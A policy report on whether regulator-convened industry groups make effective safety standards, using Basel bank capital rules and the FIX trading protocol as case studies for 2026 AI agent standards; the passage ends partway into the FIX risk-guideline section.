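# Do regulator-convened industry groups produce effective technical safety standards?

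## What regulator-convened groups do and how to judge them

A technical standard is a written specification that many firms follow in the same way, such as the format of a payment message or the crash test that a car must pass. Public authorities write some of these standards themselves, but they often bring in the companies that will have to follow them. A regulator-convened group is a body in which firms help write technical standards at a public authority's request or order, or under its oversight. The old question of whether such groups produce effective safety standards has two parts: whether a standard raised the minimum level of safety, and whether it protected established firms from competitors.

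The question has returned with AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as making a payment or changing code. In early 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal standards agency, launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative. The law firm Pillsbury told financial institutions that engaging early may let them help shape the standards before those standards reach procurement rules and bank supervision. International Business Times' *AI Agents Are Buying Things Online* (2026) reported that by August a 40-member industry body governed the standard that agents use to spend money, while the US government had issued no rules of its own. In October four British regulators set out how existing law applies to personal agents, in the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026).

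Companies and commentators most often use finance as the model. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that three leading AI developers based their plan for a standards body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organization for US brokerage firms. *AI Standards Push Can Borrow From the Payments Playbook* (PYMNTS, 2026) points instead to payments, where standards turn broad questions of trust into testable technical requirements. Both comparisons are reasonable, but finance includes several different ways of writing standards, and a lesson from one may not apply to another.

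### Four arrangements

Supervisors may write the rules themselves after consulting industry. When the Basel Committee sets bank capital rules, for example, banks comment and lobby, and supervisors decide.

Alternatively, an authority may order firms to build a standard, usually with a deadline. Britain did this when it made its largest banks open customer data to other companies. Or the authority may only invite firms to write one, providing a chairperson and lending its name. The Federal Reserve's committee to replace the interest-rate benchmark LIBOR began with an invitation, and Singapore's 2026 safeguards for AI agents in finance are another example of this approach.

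Finally, firms may start a standard on their own for commercial reasons, and regulators may come to rely on it years later. This happened with FIX, the message format that brokers and fund managers use to send each other trading orders.

Basel and FIX therefore fall outside the strict definition of a regulator-convened group, but they are useful comparisons. Basel shows what supervisors achieve when they draft standards alone, and FIX shows what firms achieve without a request from any authority.

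An order differs from an invitation in having a legal backstop, meaning a law, order, deadline or credible threat of one that takes effect if firms do not adopt the standard. But an invitation from a regulator known to be holding a draft rule in reserve works much like an order. A project can also move from one arrangement to another. Stan reported that the AI developers at first wanted federal oversight for their standards body, then went ahead without it after a draft White House order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

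### Working together and being safe

An interoperability standard is a shared format or protocol that lets different firms' systems work together, whether or not it makes them safer. A safety standard requires some level of protection. For example, when an agent buys a train ticket, the interoperability standard sets the format for the price, the seller and the customer's account in the agent's message. The safety standard requires the bank to refuse the payment if it exceeds the customer's limit.

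The two can overlap. Andrew Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, an industry association for login standards, argued in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that purchases by AI agents need cryptographic proof that a human authorized them, and within what limits. A shared format for that proof makes it possible to check but doesn't require any bank to check it.

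Firms also have different reasons to adopt message formats and safety standards. Each company that adopts a shared format makes it more useful to the rest, which tends to encourage others to join. A safeguard costs money and may slow the product, while much of the benefit goes to customers and other firms, so a company that skips it can do better than one that adopts it. The spread of a message format through a whole market is therefore weak evidence that the same companies could agree on a safety standard and keep to it.

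The main test of a safety standard is whether it raises the safety floor, meaning the level of protection that the least careful firm provides in practice. If ten careful firms sign a standard they already meet and an eleventh ignores it, the standard has not raised the floor.

### The case for convening

Firms hold much of the technical knowledge. Legislators who list technical threats in advance can miss the ones that matter later. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis of the European Union's AI Act, gives an example. Article 15 of the Act names the attacks that high-risk systems must resist, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The list fits agents badly because an attacker can have an agent carry out a harmful plan in steps that each look innocent. Engineers who run agents every day are likely to see such failures before legislators do.

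A further argument comes from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, published in 2026, describes in-house lawyers who will not let researchers call their counterparts at rival laboratories. The US agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024, which left the lawyers with less guidance. Chris Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, a safety association of large AI developers. He testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to detect distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of theirs, and "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". The article was written by people who helped develop the idea behind a bill to protect such talks, so they have a stake in the diagnosis, but Meserole's testimony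 provides a specific example.

On September 18, 2026, four subscribers filed an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged pact to slow AI development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to each company slowing down on its own, or to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation.

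It is less clear how much protection from antitrust claims an authority can give. In 2014 the US agencies said that antitrust law did not prevent legitimate sharing of information about cyberattacks. Just Security recounts that Congress still had to legislate the following year, because an agency's statement does not stop private plaintiffs or claims under state law.

Several lawyers think antitrust law is a smaller obstacle than the companies suggest. Miller says in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate implies. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of a panel of antitrust experts opposed an exemption but would have welcomed guidance, and one thought a standard-setting organization could handle safety under current law. An agreement to delay products is legally much riskier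 than an agreement on how to test them. The antitrust argument for having a regulator convene the group is therefore strongest when the proposed standard would limit what firms release or when, and rather weak when the standard only describes a test.

A laboratory that is the first to spend three extra months on testing may also lose customers to one that does not, even if both would prefer a market in which everybody tests. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, treats this as a collective-action problem and lists shared technical standards among the remedies, because they raise the baseline for all firms and let outsiders compare them. A standard solves the problem only if each firm can trust the others to comply. Outside checks and a legal backstop can provide that trust in a way that meetings cannot.

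### The case against

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler made the classic argument that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and serves mainly the industry's interests. Later writers call this regulatory capture. Stigler treated the state's power to coerce as something firms try to obtain. He argued that they have more reason to seek control over entry than cash, because new entrants would claim a share of the cash. The Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, had not allowed a new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. In his account, firms win these favors because each has a great deal at stake, while the cost to any one voter is too small to be worth fighting over.

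Stigler's evidence did not fully support his thesis. He found that American states set stricter truck weight limits where railroads ran shorter hauls and so competed more directly with trucks, and he attributed this to the railroads' influence. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that sparsely populated states have both longer rail hauls and less reason to worry about heavy trucks, which could also explain the pattern. They add that he assumed a conflict between private and public interests without showing it. A rule can serve an industry and the public at once. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) accepted that political distortion is widespread but denied that regulation is always worse than the problem it addresses.

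*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely where technology moves fast, resources are concentrated and companies know more than their regulators. In AI, that knowledge gap is also the main reason to convene firms, so the authority that most needs their help is the least able to tell good advice from self-serving advice.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues in partial defense that capture need not involve corruption and that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules that keep competitors out. That record has looked less reassuring since September 2026, when the chair of the Federal Trade Commission doubted the sincerity of AI companies that sought safety rules and antitrust exemptions together, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration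 later called the exemption request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Officials' suspicions about motive do not prove much, which is one reason to judge standards by their effects.

Those effects can harm competitors even when everyone in the room is sincere. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, modeled a market with one dominant firm and a fringe of small ones. Anything that raises the small firms' marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit, makes them produce less, and the market price rises. The dominant firm may face higher costs too. At its original output it still gains if

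price increase > increase in its own average cost.

This condition is easier to meet when customers cut back less in response to higher prices. Unlike selling below cost to ruin a competitor, the strategy needs no period of losses, and the rival does not have to leave the market. Salop and Scheffman's example was a mandatory product standard, which may shut out rivals and cost the dominant firm almost nothing. Their model also allows for a standard that makes customers value the product more, in which case they may be better off even at a higher price.

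Much of the cost of meeting a safety standard is fixed, such as the cost of a testing team, an auditor or a monitoring system. *Raising rivals' fixed costs*, by Hviid and Olczak, extends the theory to these costs. To see why they matter, suppose compliance costs $10 million a year regardless of firm size, and every firm earns a profit of 10% of revenue before compliance costs.

| | Large firm | Small firm |
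|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $10 billion | $50 million |
| Compliance cost | $10 million | $10 million |
| Cost as a share of revenue | 0.1% | 20% |
| Profit before the cost | $1 billion | $5 million |
| Result after the cost | $990 million profit | $5 million loss |

At that margin, a firm needs $100 million in revenue to break even. Exempting small firms could protect competition but may not raise the minimum level of safety, because a hijacked agent from a small company can empty a bank account just as one from a large company can. Authorities can reduce this conflict by tying duties to the size of the transactions an agent may make, or by paying for free testing tools.

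Entrenchment is the protection a standard gives established firms through costs, access terms or control over its content. The example covers costs. Control over content depends on who has a seat. Stigler observed that politics often gives small firms more weight than the market does. Under the US oil import quotas of 1959, for example, the smallest refiners received quotas worth 11.4% of their daily input and the largest 3.8%. Small firms can influence legislators by voting and lobbying, but they may have no place in an industry group. Just Security notes that the Frontier Model Forum has no startups among its members. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, raised this complaint in a September 2026 blog post quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Gomez wrote that nobody disputes the need for guardrails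 and that the "dispute is over who writes them."

Consensus tends to weaken standards, because if every member can block a draft, the standard can be no stricter than the least willing member will accept. Majority voting helps a little, though outvoted members can leave a voluntary group. A legal backstop helps more, because a reluctant firm then has to compare the draft with the rule the regulator would impose, rather than with no rule at all. Firms' interest in raising rivals' costs also tends to make standards expensive, so a standard can easily be both weak and expensive if it requires a lot of paperwork and provides very little protection.

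### The test for each case

Six questions apply to every case:

- Who convened the group?
- Who wrote the text?
- What binds firms to it?
- Who checks that they comply?
- What happened to harm, compared with a plausible alternative?
- What happened to competitors?

Documents usually show who convened a group and who wrote its standard, although a committee may sign a text that two large members drafted. The evidence that a standard binds firms is a legal backstop or a commercial equivalent, such as a large customer that refuses to deal with firms outside the standard. The main distinction in how compliance is checked is between outside examination and attestation, which is a firm's own statement that it meets the standard. Attestation is cheap, and it can work where a false statement is likely to be discovered and penalized. Otherwise it is weak evidence of what the least careful firm does,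 and that firm determines the industry's minimum level of safety.

A standard's effect on harm is the hardest to judge. Accidents or losses may fall after a standard appears because technology improved or because the worst firms had already failed. The results should be compared with what would probably have happened otherwise, whether the regulator had written the rule alone, firms had written it alone, or nobody had written anything. The number of firms that signed does not measure harm. For a standard only a few months old, there may be no measure of harm yet, in which case its effect is unknown, even if the text looks good.

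Effects on competitors need the same kind of comparison. Large firms that stay large after a standard is introduced may have better products. Stronger signs that the standard entrenched them are compliance costs that fall hardest on small firms, fees or technical terms that incumbents control, and a drop in new entrants that did not occur in similar markets. A standard can also help newcomers by requiring incumbents to share data or connections that newcomers could not have obtained on their own.

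## The Basel Committee and bank capital rules

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision is a group of central banks and bank supervisors that writes international standards, above all for how much capital a bank must have. In June 1974, the West German authorities closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a Cologne bank that had lost heavily on currency trades. Other banks had paid Herstatt in marks that day and were still waiting for dollars in New York. In response, the central bank governors of the Group of Ten (G10), a group of large industrial economies, founded the committee at the end of that year. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) hosts it in Basel. The committee has since grown to 45 institutions from 28 jurisdictions, according to the BIS's *History of the Basel Committee*.

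Banks have no seat on the Basel Committee, which has no direct power over them. *International organizations*, published by Poland's financial supervisor, KNF, states that the committee is not a supranational authority and that its guidelines are not legally binding. In the committee's charter, members promise to apply its standards in full to their internationally active banks. Each country then writes the standards into its own rules, which may be stricter, and members have reviewed one another's rules since 2012.

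Legal enforcement is therefore strong for banks in countries that have adopted the standard, because examiners can restrict their business. It is weak for countries themselves, which face a critical report from their peers if they delay or dilute the standard.

### Capital and risk weights

Capital is mainly the money that shareholders have put into a bank, plus the profits it has kept. It absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. Suppose a bank lends 100, using 92 from depositors and 8 of capital. If it loses 5 on the loans, the shareholders bear the loss and the depositors are safe. If it loses 10, it is insolvent, because it has 90 left and owes depositors 92.

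Shareholders usually prefer a bank to hold less capital because the same profit then gives them a higher return. A profit of 1 is a 12.5% return on capital of 8, but a 25% return on capital of 4. Depositors, other banks and governments bear much of the extra risk, so a thinly capitalized bank can offer cheaper loans than a careful one. A minimum requirement is meant to stop banks from competing by cutting capital.

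A risk weight adjusts the capital requirement to the type of loan. The bank multiplies each asset by its weight, adds up the results to get its risk-weighted assets, and compares its capital with the total. Under the 1988 agreement, later called Basel I, capital had to be at least 8% of risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992. The government debt of most rich countries had a weight of 0%, home mortgages 50% and ordinary loans to companies 100%. A bank with 100 of each therefore had risk-weighted assets of 150 and needed capital of 12.

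The committee meant Basel I to strengthen banks and to make competition between them fairer. The Latin American debt crisis had raised fears that the largest banks' capital was shrinking as their risks grew, and different national rules gave some countries' banks a cost advantage.

### What Basel I changed

Ten years after the agreement, a working group of supervisors and central bank economists reviewed more than 130 research papers on it. *Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour* (Jackson, Furfine and colleagues, 1999) reports that the average capital ratio of major G10 banks rose from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996. Ratios rose most in countries that had started near or below the 8% minimum, as one would expect if it had made a difference.

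The cause is still hard to establish because all the G10 countries adopted the standard at about the same time, leaving no similar countries without it for comparison. Investors may have demanded more capital anyway, and a common measure made weak banks easier to spot. British and American supervisors also set higher requirements for individual banks. Jackson and colleagues put more trust in studies of individual banks, several of which found that firmly applied requirements made weak banks rebuild their capital faster. One of these studies, *The Impact of Capital Requirements on U.K. Bank Behaviour* (Ediz, Michael and Perraudin, 1998), found that requirements affected British banks over and above the effect of the banks' own capital targets, and that banks responded mostly by raising capital.

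A bank can also raise its capital ratio by lending less. There was some evidence that pressure on capital held back lending in the United States in the early 1990s, especially for real estate and small companies. This effect is difficult to separate from that of the recession, because in a recession loan losses reduce banks' capital at the same time as customers stop asking for new loans.

The more lasting problem was that the weights were crude. A loan to a very safe company required the same capital, 8 per 100 lent, as a loan to a risky one. Banks that thought this was far too much for safe loans could package those loans and sell them to investors, which is called securitization, and keep the riskier ones. This left them with more risk for the same reported capital ratio. By March 1998 the ten largest US bank holding companies had about $200 billion of non-mortgage securitizations outstanding,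 equal on average to more than a quarter of their risk-weighted loans. Securitization had other purposes too, but Jackson and colleagues concluded that for some banks this avoidance was starting to make the ratios meaningless.

Basel I appears to have raised the minimum level of safety at first, before the largest banks learned to operate below it. The working group found no persuasive evidence on whether the agreement had made competition between banks more equal. Differences between countries in accounting rules and the cost of raising capital probably mattered more.

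### Basel II and the banks' own models

The committee responded by tying capital more closely to risk. In a 1996 amendment, it had already let banks use internal models for trading losses. It proposed extending this approach to loans in 1999 and published the new rules, Basel II, in 2004. A bank could use a standardized approach, with weights fixed by supervisors, or seek approval for an internal ratings-based approach, in which its own estimates went into a formula.

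The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) sets out the reasoning. Some borrowers default every year, and banks are expected to cover the average loss through interest charges and provisions, which are sums set aside for bad loans. Capital is for the losses above that average. The formula estimates the loss in a year so bad that only one in a thousand is worse, then subtracts the average loss:

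K = LGD × [N((G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)) − PD] × maturity adjustment

The symbols have these meanings:

- K is the capital required, as a share of the amount lent.
- PD, the probability of default, is the share of similar borrowers that the bank expects to default within a year, on average.
- LGD, loss given default, is the share of the loan that the bank expects to lose if the borrower defaults in a downturn.
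- R is the asset correlation, which measures how strongly borrowers' fortunes depend on the general state of the economy.
- N is the standard normal distribution function. It turns a position on the bell curve into a probability.
- G is the inverse of N and turns a probability into a position on the curve. G(0.999), about 3.09, represents the one-in-a-thousand bad year.

The maturity adjustment raises the charge for longer loans, because a borrower has more time to deteriorate. With M for the maturity in years, it is

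(1 + (M − 2.5) × b) / (1 − 1.5 × b), where b = (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)².

Supervisors, not banks, set the correlation. For large companies it falls from 24% for the safest borrowers towards 12% for the riskiest, on the theory that a weak company is more likely to fail for reasons of its own:

R = 0.12 × w + 0.24 × (1 − w), where w = (1 − e^(−50 × PD)) / (1 − e^(−50)).

The risk weight is 12.5 × K, since 12.5 is 1 divided by 8%. The table applies the formula to a loan to a large company, assuming a loss given default of 45% and a maturity of 2.5 years. Only the bank's estimate of the default probability varies.

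| | PD of 1% | PD of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, R | 0.193 | 0.213 |
| Default rate in the very bad year | 14.0% | 9.8% |
| Loss above the average, per 100 lent | 5.86 | 4.17 |
| Maturity adjustment | 1.26 | 1.33 |
| Capital required, per 100 lent | 7.39 | 5.57 |
| Risk weight | 92.3% | 69.6% |

Halving the estimate cuts required capital by about a quarter. On €10 billion of such loans, the bank would need about €557 million instead of €739 million.

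Supervisors would have trouble catching an estimated default probability that was half the true value. Defaults cluster in bad years, so most years look better than the average. Under the formula's own assumptions, a large portfolio with a true default probability of 1% would have a default rate of 0.5% or less in about half of all years. A bank that reported 0.5% could cite several years of results that supported its estimate. The committee chose the 99.9% confidence level partly to protect against errors in banks' estimates. That margin helps more when the errors are modest and fall in both directions than when banks have a reason to err on the low side. The same conflict of interest arises when AI companies test their own models.

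The simpler version of the ratings-based approach let a bank estimate only the probability of default. The advanced version also let it estimate the loss given default and the amount the borrower would owe at default. Capital is proportional to loss given default, so reducing that estimate from 45% to 36% lowers the requirement by a fifth.

### Did banks shade their estimates?

The best evidence comes from Germany, where banks moved to the model-based approach in stages. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) uses data on individual loans to compare those under the new approach with those still under the standardized one. In the working-paper version, the default rates that banks estimated for regulation were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the actual rates. Loans made under the model-based approach defaulted more often and lost more money, yet had lower risk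 weights.

Banks charged higher interest rates on the loans they had made under the model-based approach, which implies that their loan officers saw a risk that the regulatory estimates left out. This suggests that the low estimates were not simply a failure to predict the defaults of the 2008 financial crisis, which fell within the study period and which an unbiased model might also have missed. In the published version, banks with more to gain from understating risk also understated it more.

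*The manipulation of Basel risk-weights* (Mariathasan and Merrouche, 2014) studied 115 banks in 21 OECD countries that eventually won approval for the ratings-based approach. After approval, the banks' risk-weighted assets fell as a share of their total assets. Better measurement could explain part of the fall, because the old weights had been too high for safe loans. But the fall was larger at weakly capitalized banks, in countries where supervisors had weak legal powers, and where supervisors oversaw many banks using the approach. Manipulation would produce that pattern, while better measurement would not obviously do so. This evidence is more indirect than the German study's because it doesn't compare each estimate with what later happened to the loan.

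In *Analysis of risk-weighted assets for credit risk in the banking book* (2013), the committee had 32 large international banks assess the same borrowers. Their estimates differed enough to move a bank's reported capital ratio up to 2 percentage points above or below a 10% benchmark, though most banks were closer to it. Two banks with identical loans could have reported 8% and 12%. The committee also found that real differences in what banks owned explained up to three-quarters of the variation in average risk weights across a larger group. A companion study of trading portfolios, published the same year, also found considerable variation.

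Banks' models can disagree without anyone cheating, because large companies and governments rarely default and banks have little data on them. But the disagreement does mean that a reported capital ratio was a poor guide to how safe a bank was. Only a comparison with actual defaults can show whether the errors favored the banks, and the German study found that they did.

The financial crisis exposed the weakness of the whole system, although Basel II arrived too late to be the main cause of the crisis. Most European banks started using it in 2007 or 2008, and American commercial banks were still under rules based on Basel I. According to the BIS, banks entered the crisis with too much debt and too little cash, and at its peak many people stopped believing the ratios that banks reported.

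### How much influence did large banks have?

The political scientist Ranjit Lall, in *From failure to failure* (2012), explains Basel II as regulatory capture. Large international banks had the best access to the committee and learned of its plans early, so they could shape the proposals. By the time smaller banks and banks from emerging markets joined the discussion, the main choices were hard to change. In Lall's view, the large banks used this advantage to win lower capital requirements at their competitors' expense.

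In *Transnational regulatory capture?* (2012), Kevin Young studied the lobbying of the committee and reached a more mixed conclusion. Bank lobbyists had extensive access, but this did not reliably give them influence, and supervisors rejected some of their demands. Young also argues that a rule that benefits large banks does not prove that they obtained it, because supervisors may have chosen it for their own reasons.

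The 1999 review showed that large banks were getting around Basel I, which gave supervisors good reason to adopt a rule that followed risk more closely. Such a rule would have reduced the capital charge on safe loans even if no bank had lobbied for it.

The committee's explanatory note contains evidence for both sides. The committee based its retail correlations partly on large international banks' own capital figures, which fits Lall's account. It worked backwards to find the correlations that would roughly reproduce those figures, and checked them against supervisors' records of losses. The large banks therefore supplied some of the data behind the formula as well as the estimates that went into it. Until its third consultation paper, the committee had also planned to include average losses in the capital requirement. Dropping them from the final version reduced the requirement, though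 banks had to show that they held enough provisions.

The Committee made other choices that a fully captured body would have avoided. It did not let banks use their own complete models of how loans in a portfolio interact, which would have let each bank claim a discount for diversification. According to the note, this would have been too complex for most banks and supervisors. Supervisors kept control of the correlations and the confidence level. They also limited how fast capital could fall. Under the BIS text of Basel II, banks moving to the new approach had temporary capital floors of 95%, then 90% and 80%, of an amount based on the Basel I requirement.

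Lall's account therefore seems right about the direction of influence but too strong about its extent. Large banks did not have to win every argument, because they had data that supervisors needed and, once the committee accepted internal estimates, each bank could lower its own capital requirement without further lobbying.

### The effect on small banks

A ratings-based model requires years of default records, specialist staff and a supervisor's approval. These costs vary little with a bank's size, so the approach made sense mainly for large banks. Small banks kept the standardized risk weights and faced higher capital requirements on some of the same kinds of loans.

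Home mortgages show how large the difference could be. Basel II's standardized approach gave an ordinary mortgage a risk weight of 35%, or 2.8 of capital per 100 lent. The ratings-based formula for mortgages fixes the correlation at 0.15 and has no maturity adjustment. For a default probability of 0.5% and a loss given default of 15%, the formula gives a risk weight of 11.7%, or 0.94 of capital per 100 lent. On a £200,000 mortgage, the small bank needs £5,600 of capital and the large bank about £1,870. If capital costs ten percentage points a year more than deposits, the large bank can charge about 0.19 percentage points less interest and earn the same return.

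The gap may have been partly justified if the fixed weight was too high for safe mortgages. But a small bank with equally safe mortgages could not get the lower requirement without paying for a model. Behn, Haselmann and Vig found that German banks that adopted models got lower capital charges and expanded their lending at the expense of smaller banks without them.

The disadvantage may also have affected safety. *Bank size and risk-taking under Basel II* (Hakenes and Schnabel, 2011) presents a theoretical model in which banks compete for borrowers and choose how much risk to take. Small banks may benefit if every bank uses internal ratings, but if banks can choose between the approaches, large banks gain an advantage and stronger competition pushes small ones into riskier lending. Total risk in the system may then rise. The model describes incentives and doesn't measure actual risk-taking,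 but it shows how an advantage for established firms can work against the safety floor.

### Basel III and the output floor

Basel III, which the committee agreed on in 2010, required banks to hold more capital and gave a larger role to common equity, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first. Banks also had to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of stress. A new leverage ratio set a minimum level of capital relative to a bank's total assets, regardless of their risk weights, so a bank could not meet it by lowering a default estimate.

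In 2017 the committee added an output floor, which limits how much a bank can save by using models. Total risk-weighted assets become the larger of two amounts:

- the total that the bank gets with its approved models
- 72.5% of the total under the standardized approaches

If a bank's models put its risk-weighted assets at €60 billion and the standardized approaches put them at €100 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion. Its minimum capital, at 8% of risk-weighted assets, rises from €4.8 billion to €5.8 billion.

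The floor narrows the gap between large and small banks, since models can now reduce the total by at most 27.5%. It does less to stop a bank from understating its risks. Suppose a bank held only loans like the company loan in the earlier table, and that their standardized weight was 100%. An honest estimate of 1% gives a risk weight of 92.3%, well above the floor. If the bank reports 0.5% instead, the floor raises the weight from 69.6% to 72.5%, and capital from 5.57 to 5.80 per 100 lent. The bank still keeps most of the capital reduction it gained by halving its estimate. The floor mainly restrains banks whose models give results far below the standardized one.

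The committee assessed its earlier post-crisis reforms in *Evaluation of the impact and efficacy of the Basel III reforms* (2022). It concluded that banks had become more resilient and found little evidence of harm to lending or to banks' cost of capital, though the rules had become more complex. But the committee was judging its own work, and large-scale government and central bank support for borrowers during the COVID-19 pandemic makes the banks' survival of that shock a weaker test than it looks. The committee could assess little of the output floor's effect because countries had not yet implemented it. Still, banks now have much more capital of better quality than in 2007, and requirements that applied to all large banks are a more likely explanation than voluntary caution.

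### Adoption in late 2026

The European Union has applied most of the final package since January 2025 and is phasing in the floor until 2030, but it has postponed the part on trading risk more than once. Britain, after its own delays, set January 2027 as its main starting date. Both attributed their delays to uncertainty about what the United States would do, because neither wanted its banks to face stricter rules than American competitors. The Basel standards have no legal force over countries, so one large country can slow down the rest.

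The US plan has become much milder. American regulators expected their 2023 proposal to raise capital requirements by 16% for the affected bank holding companies. Under a 2024 revision, the projected rise was 9% for the largest banks, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026) attributes the failure of the 2023 plan to opposition from Congress, banks and some of the Federal Reserve's own governors. In March 2026 the agencies started again with three proposals that they expected to reduce capital modestly overall, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026). The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reports that the Fed approved them six to one, with Governor Michael Barr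 dissenting.

Banks thus had more success in Washington than in Basel, though lobbying was not the only cause. The Fed's leadership had changed, and the agencies argued that some existing requirements overlapped. They also pointed out that capital would remain far above its level before the financial crisis.

The American proposal is stricter than Basel III on internal models. The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) would abolish the "advanced approaches", the US version of the Basel II system, and have the largest banks use a standardized calculation for loans. A bank could no longer reduce its capital requirement by submitting a lower default probability. Banks could still use models for trading risk, and the consultancy Forvis Mazars' *Basel III* notes that the United States, unlike the EU and Britain, would not apply the 72.5% floor to those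 models.

The proposals do not clearly favor the largest banks over small ones. Banks other than the largest could choose whether to use the new calculation, and the agencies expected requirements to fall more for smaller banks than for large ones. One proposal would tighten the rules for banks with roughly $100 billion to $700 billion of assets by requiring them to count most unrealized gains and losses on certain securities in their capital, with a five-year transition. Silicon Valley Bank, which was in this size range, had been allowed to leave such losses out and had formally met its capital requirements before it failed in March 2023 after heavy losses on its bonds.

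Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) report in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* that the March text set no date for banks to comply, which made it hard for their risk departments to get funding for the work. The Fed has scheduled its vote on the final rules for December 10, 2026, according to Gayed (2026) in *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*. That is sixteen years after the committee agreed on Basel III and nine years after it added the output floor.

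## Electronic trading: the FIX standard, order checks and price bands

In 1992 the fund manager Fidelity Investments and the broker Salomon Brothers began writing a common format for their messages to each other about share trades. Until then their staff had dealt by telephone, and Fidelity had noticed that news from brokers could reach the wrong trader or get lost when the call ended. No regulator convened the two firms. Their format became the Financial Information eXchange (FIX) protocol. According to its own standards body, FIX now carries most electronic trading messages.

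FIX is an interoperability standard and does not keep faulty orders out of the market. The main safety rules for US electronic trading came later, from the markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC wrote one rule itself and ordered the stock exchanges to write others. The results were very uneven.

### What a FIX order contains

A FIX message is a line of text made up of numbered fields. Each field has a number, called a tag, then an equals sign and a value. The official specification, FIX Trading Community's *FIX TagValue Encoding*, includes a sample order from a fund manager to a broker. This is a shortened version, with bars in place of the invisible character that ends each field:

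`8=FIX.4.2 | 9=251 | 35=D | 49=AFUNDMGR | 56=ABROKER | 55=IBM | 54=1 | 38=5000 | 40=1 | 44=15.75 | 15=USD | 10=127`

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 8=FIX.4.2 | Version of FIX |
| 9=251 | Length of the full message body, in bytes |
| 35=D | New order for a single security |
| 49=AFUNDMGR, 56=ABROKER | Sender and recipient |
| 55=IBM | The stock |
| 54=1 | Buy |
| 38=5000 | Number of shares |
| 40=1 | Market order, to be filled at the best price available |
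| 44=15.75, 15=USD | Price and currency |
| 10=127 | Checksum |

The recipient uses the checksum to detect damage in transit. The sender adds up the numerical codes of all the characters before the checksum field, divides the total by 256 and sends the remainder. The recipient repeats the calculation, and a different remainder means that something changed on the way.

Suppose the fund manager wants 5,000 shares but types 5,000,000. Each of the three extra zeros has a code of 48, so together they add 144 to the total. The body length rises from 251 to 254, which adds another 3. Adding 147 to the original checksum of 127 gives 274, and subtracting 256 leaves 18, so the software ends the message with 10=018. This checksum is correct for the message as typed, so it doesn't reveal that the order is a thousand times too large.

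The specification treats a field as malformed if, for example, its tag or value is empty. It does not cover whether the fund can pay for the shares. Even the official sample is a little odd, since it includes a price of $15.75 although it is a market order, which accepts whatever price is available.

### Why FIX spread

Fidelity and Salomon first used FIX in 1993 and then invited Goldman Sachs, Putnam and Robert Fleming to join them. The first public version, in 1995, had 17 message types and 103 fields. The current version has 168 message types and 7,868 fields, according to *Brief History of the FIX Protocol* by the software vendor Rapid Addition. The vendor adds that only about 20 pages of the 1995 document explained how to use the standard, so firms interpreted it differently and still do.

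Many brokers and exchanges did not want FIX because customers who had written software for a firm's own format were less likely to leave. Brennan Carley, then at the electronic broker Instinet, recalls in Markets Media's *FIX Phenomenon* that large fund managers, including Fidelity, told their brokers to adopt it anyway. Brokers wanted the fund managers' business, so this pressure was about as effective as a regulator's order. Research cited in WatersTechnology's *Meeting the FIX Family* later found that 80% of fund managers and other investing firms, and more than 85% of brokers, used FIX for electronic trading.

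FIX reduced entrenchment. Carley says that investors could switch brokers much more easily with FIX, which left brokers to compete on price and quality of service.

Member firms have more control over the FIX standard than outsiders do. Under the rules in FIX Trading Community's *Committees*, representatives of member firms chair the committees, and outsiders can normally sit in a new working group for only two months or four meetings before they must join or leave. But anyone can use FIX free of charge, so a small firm without a seat loses less than it would if the group were writing a costly safety requirement.

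### The voluntary risk guidelines

The FIX organization did try to write safety standards. It brought brokers together to discuss risk controls before the 2008 financial crisis, but the work lapsed. According to The TRADE's *FPL presents best practice for managing electronic trading risk* (2011), it re-formed the group in the third quarter of 2010, after the flash crash and an SEC proposal to ban "naked" access. In the flash crash, on May 6, 2010, American share prices fell more than 5% in minutes and then recovered. Naked access means a broker lets customers trade on an exchange under the broker's identity without checking their orders first.

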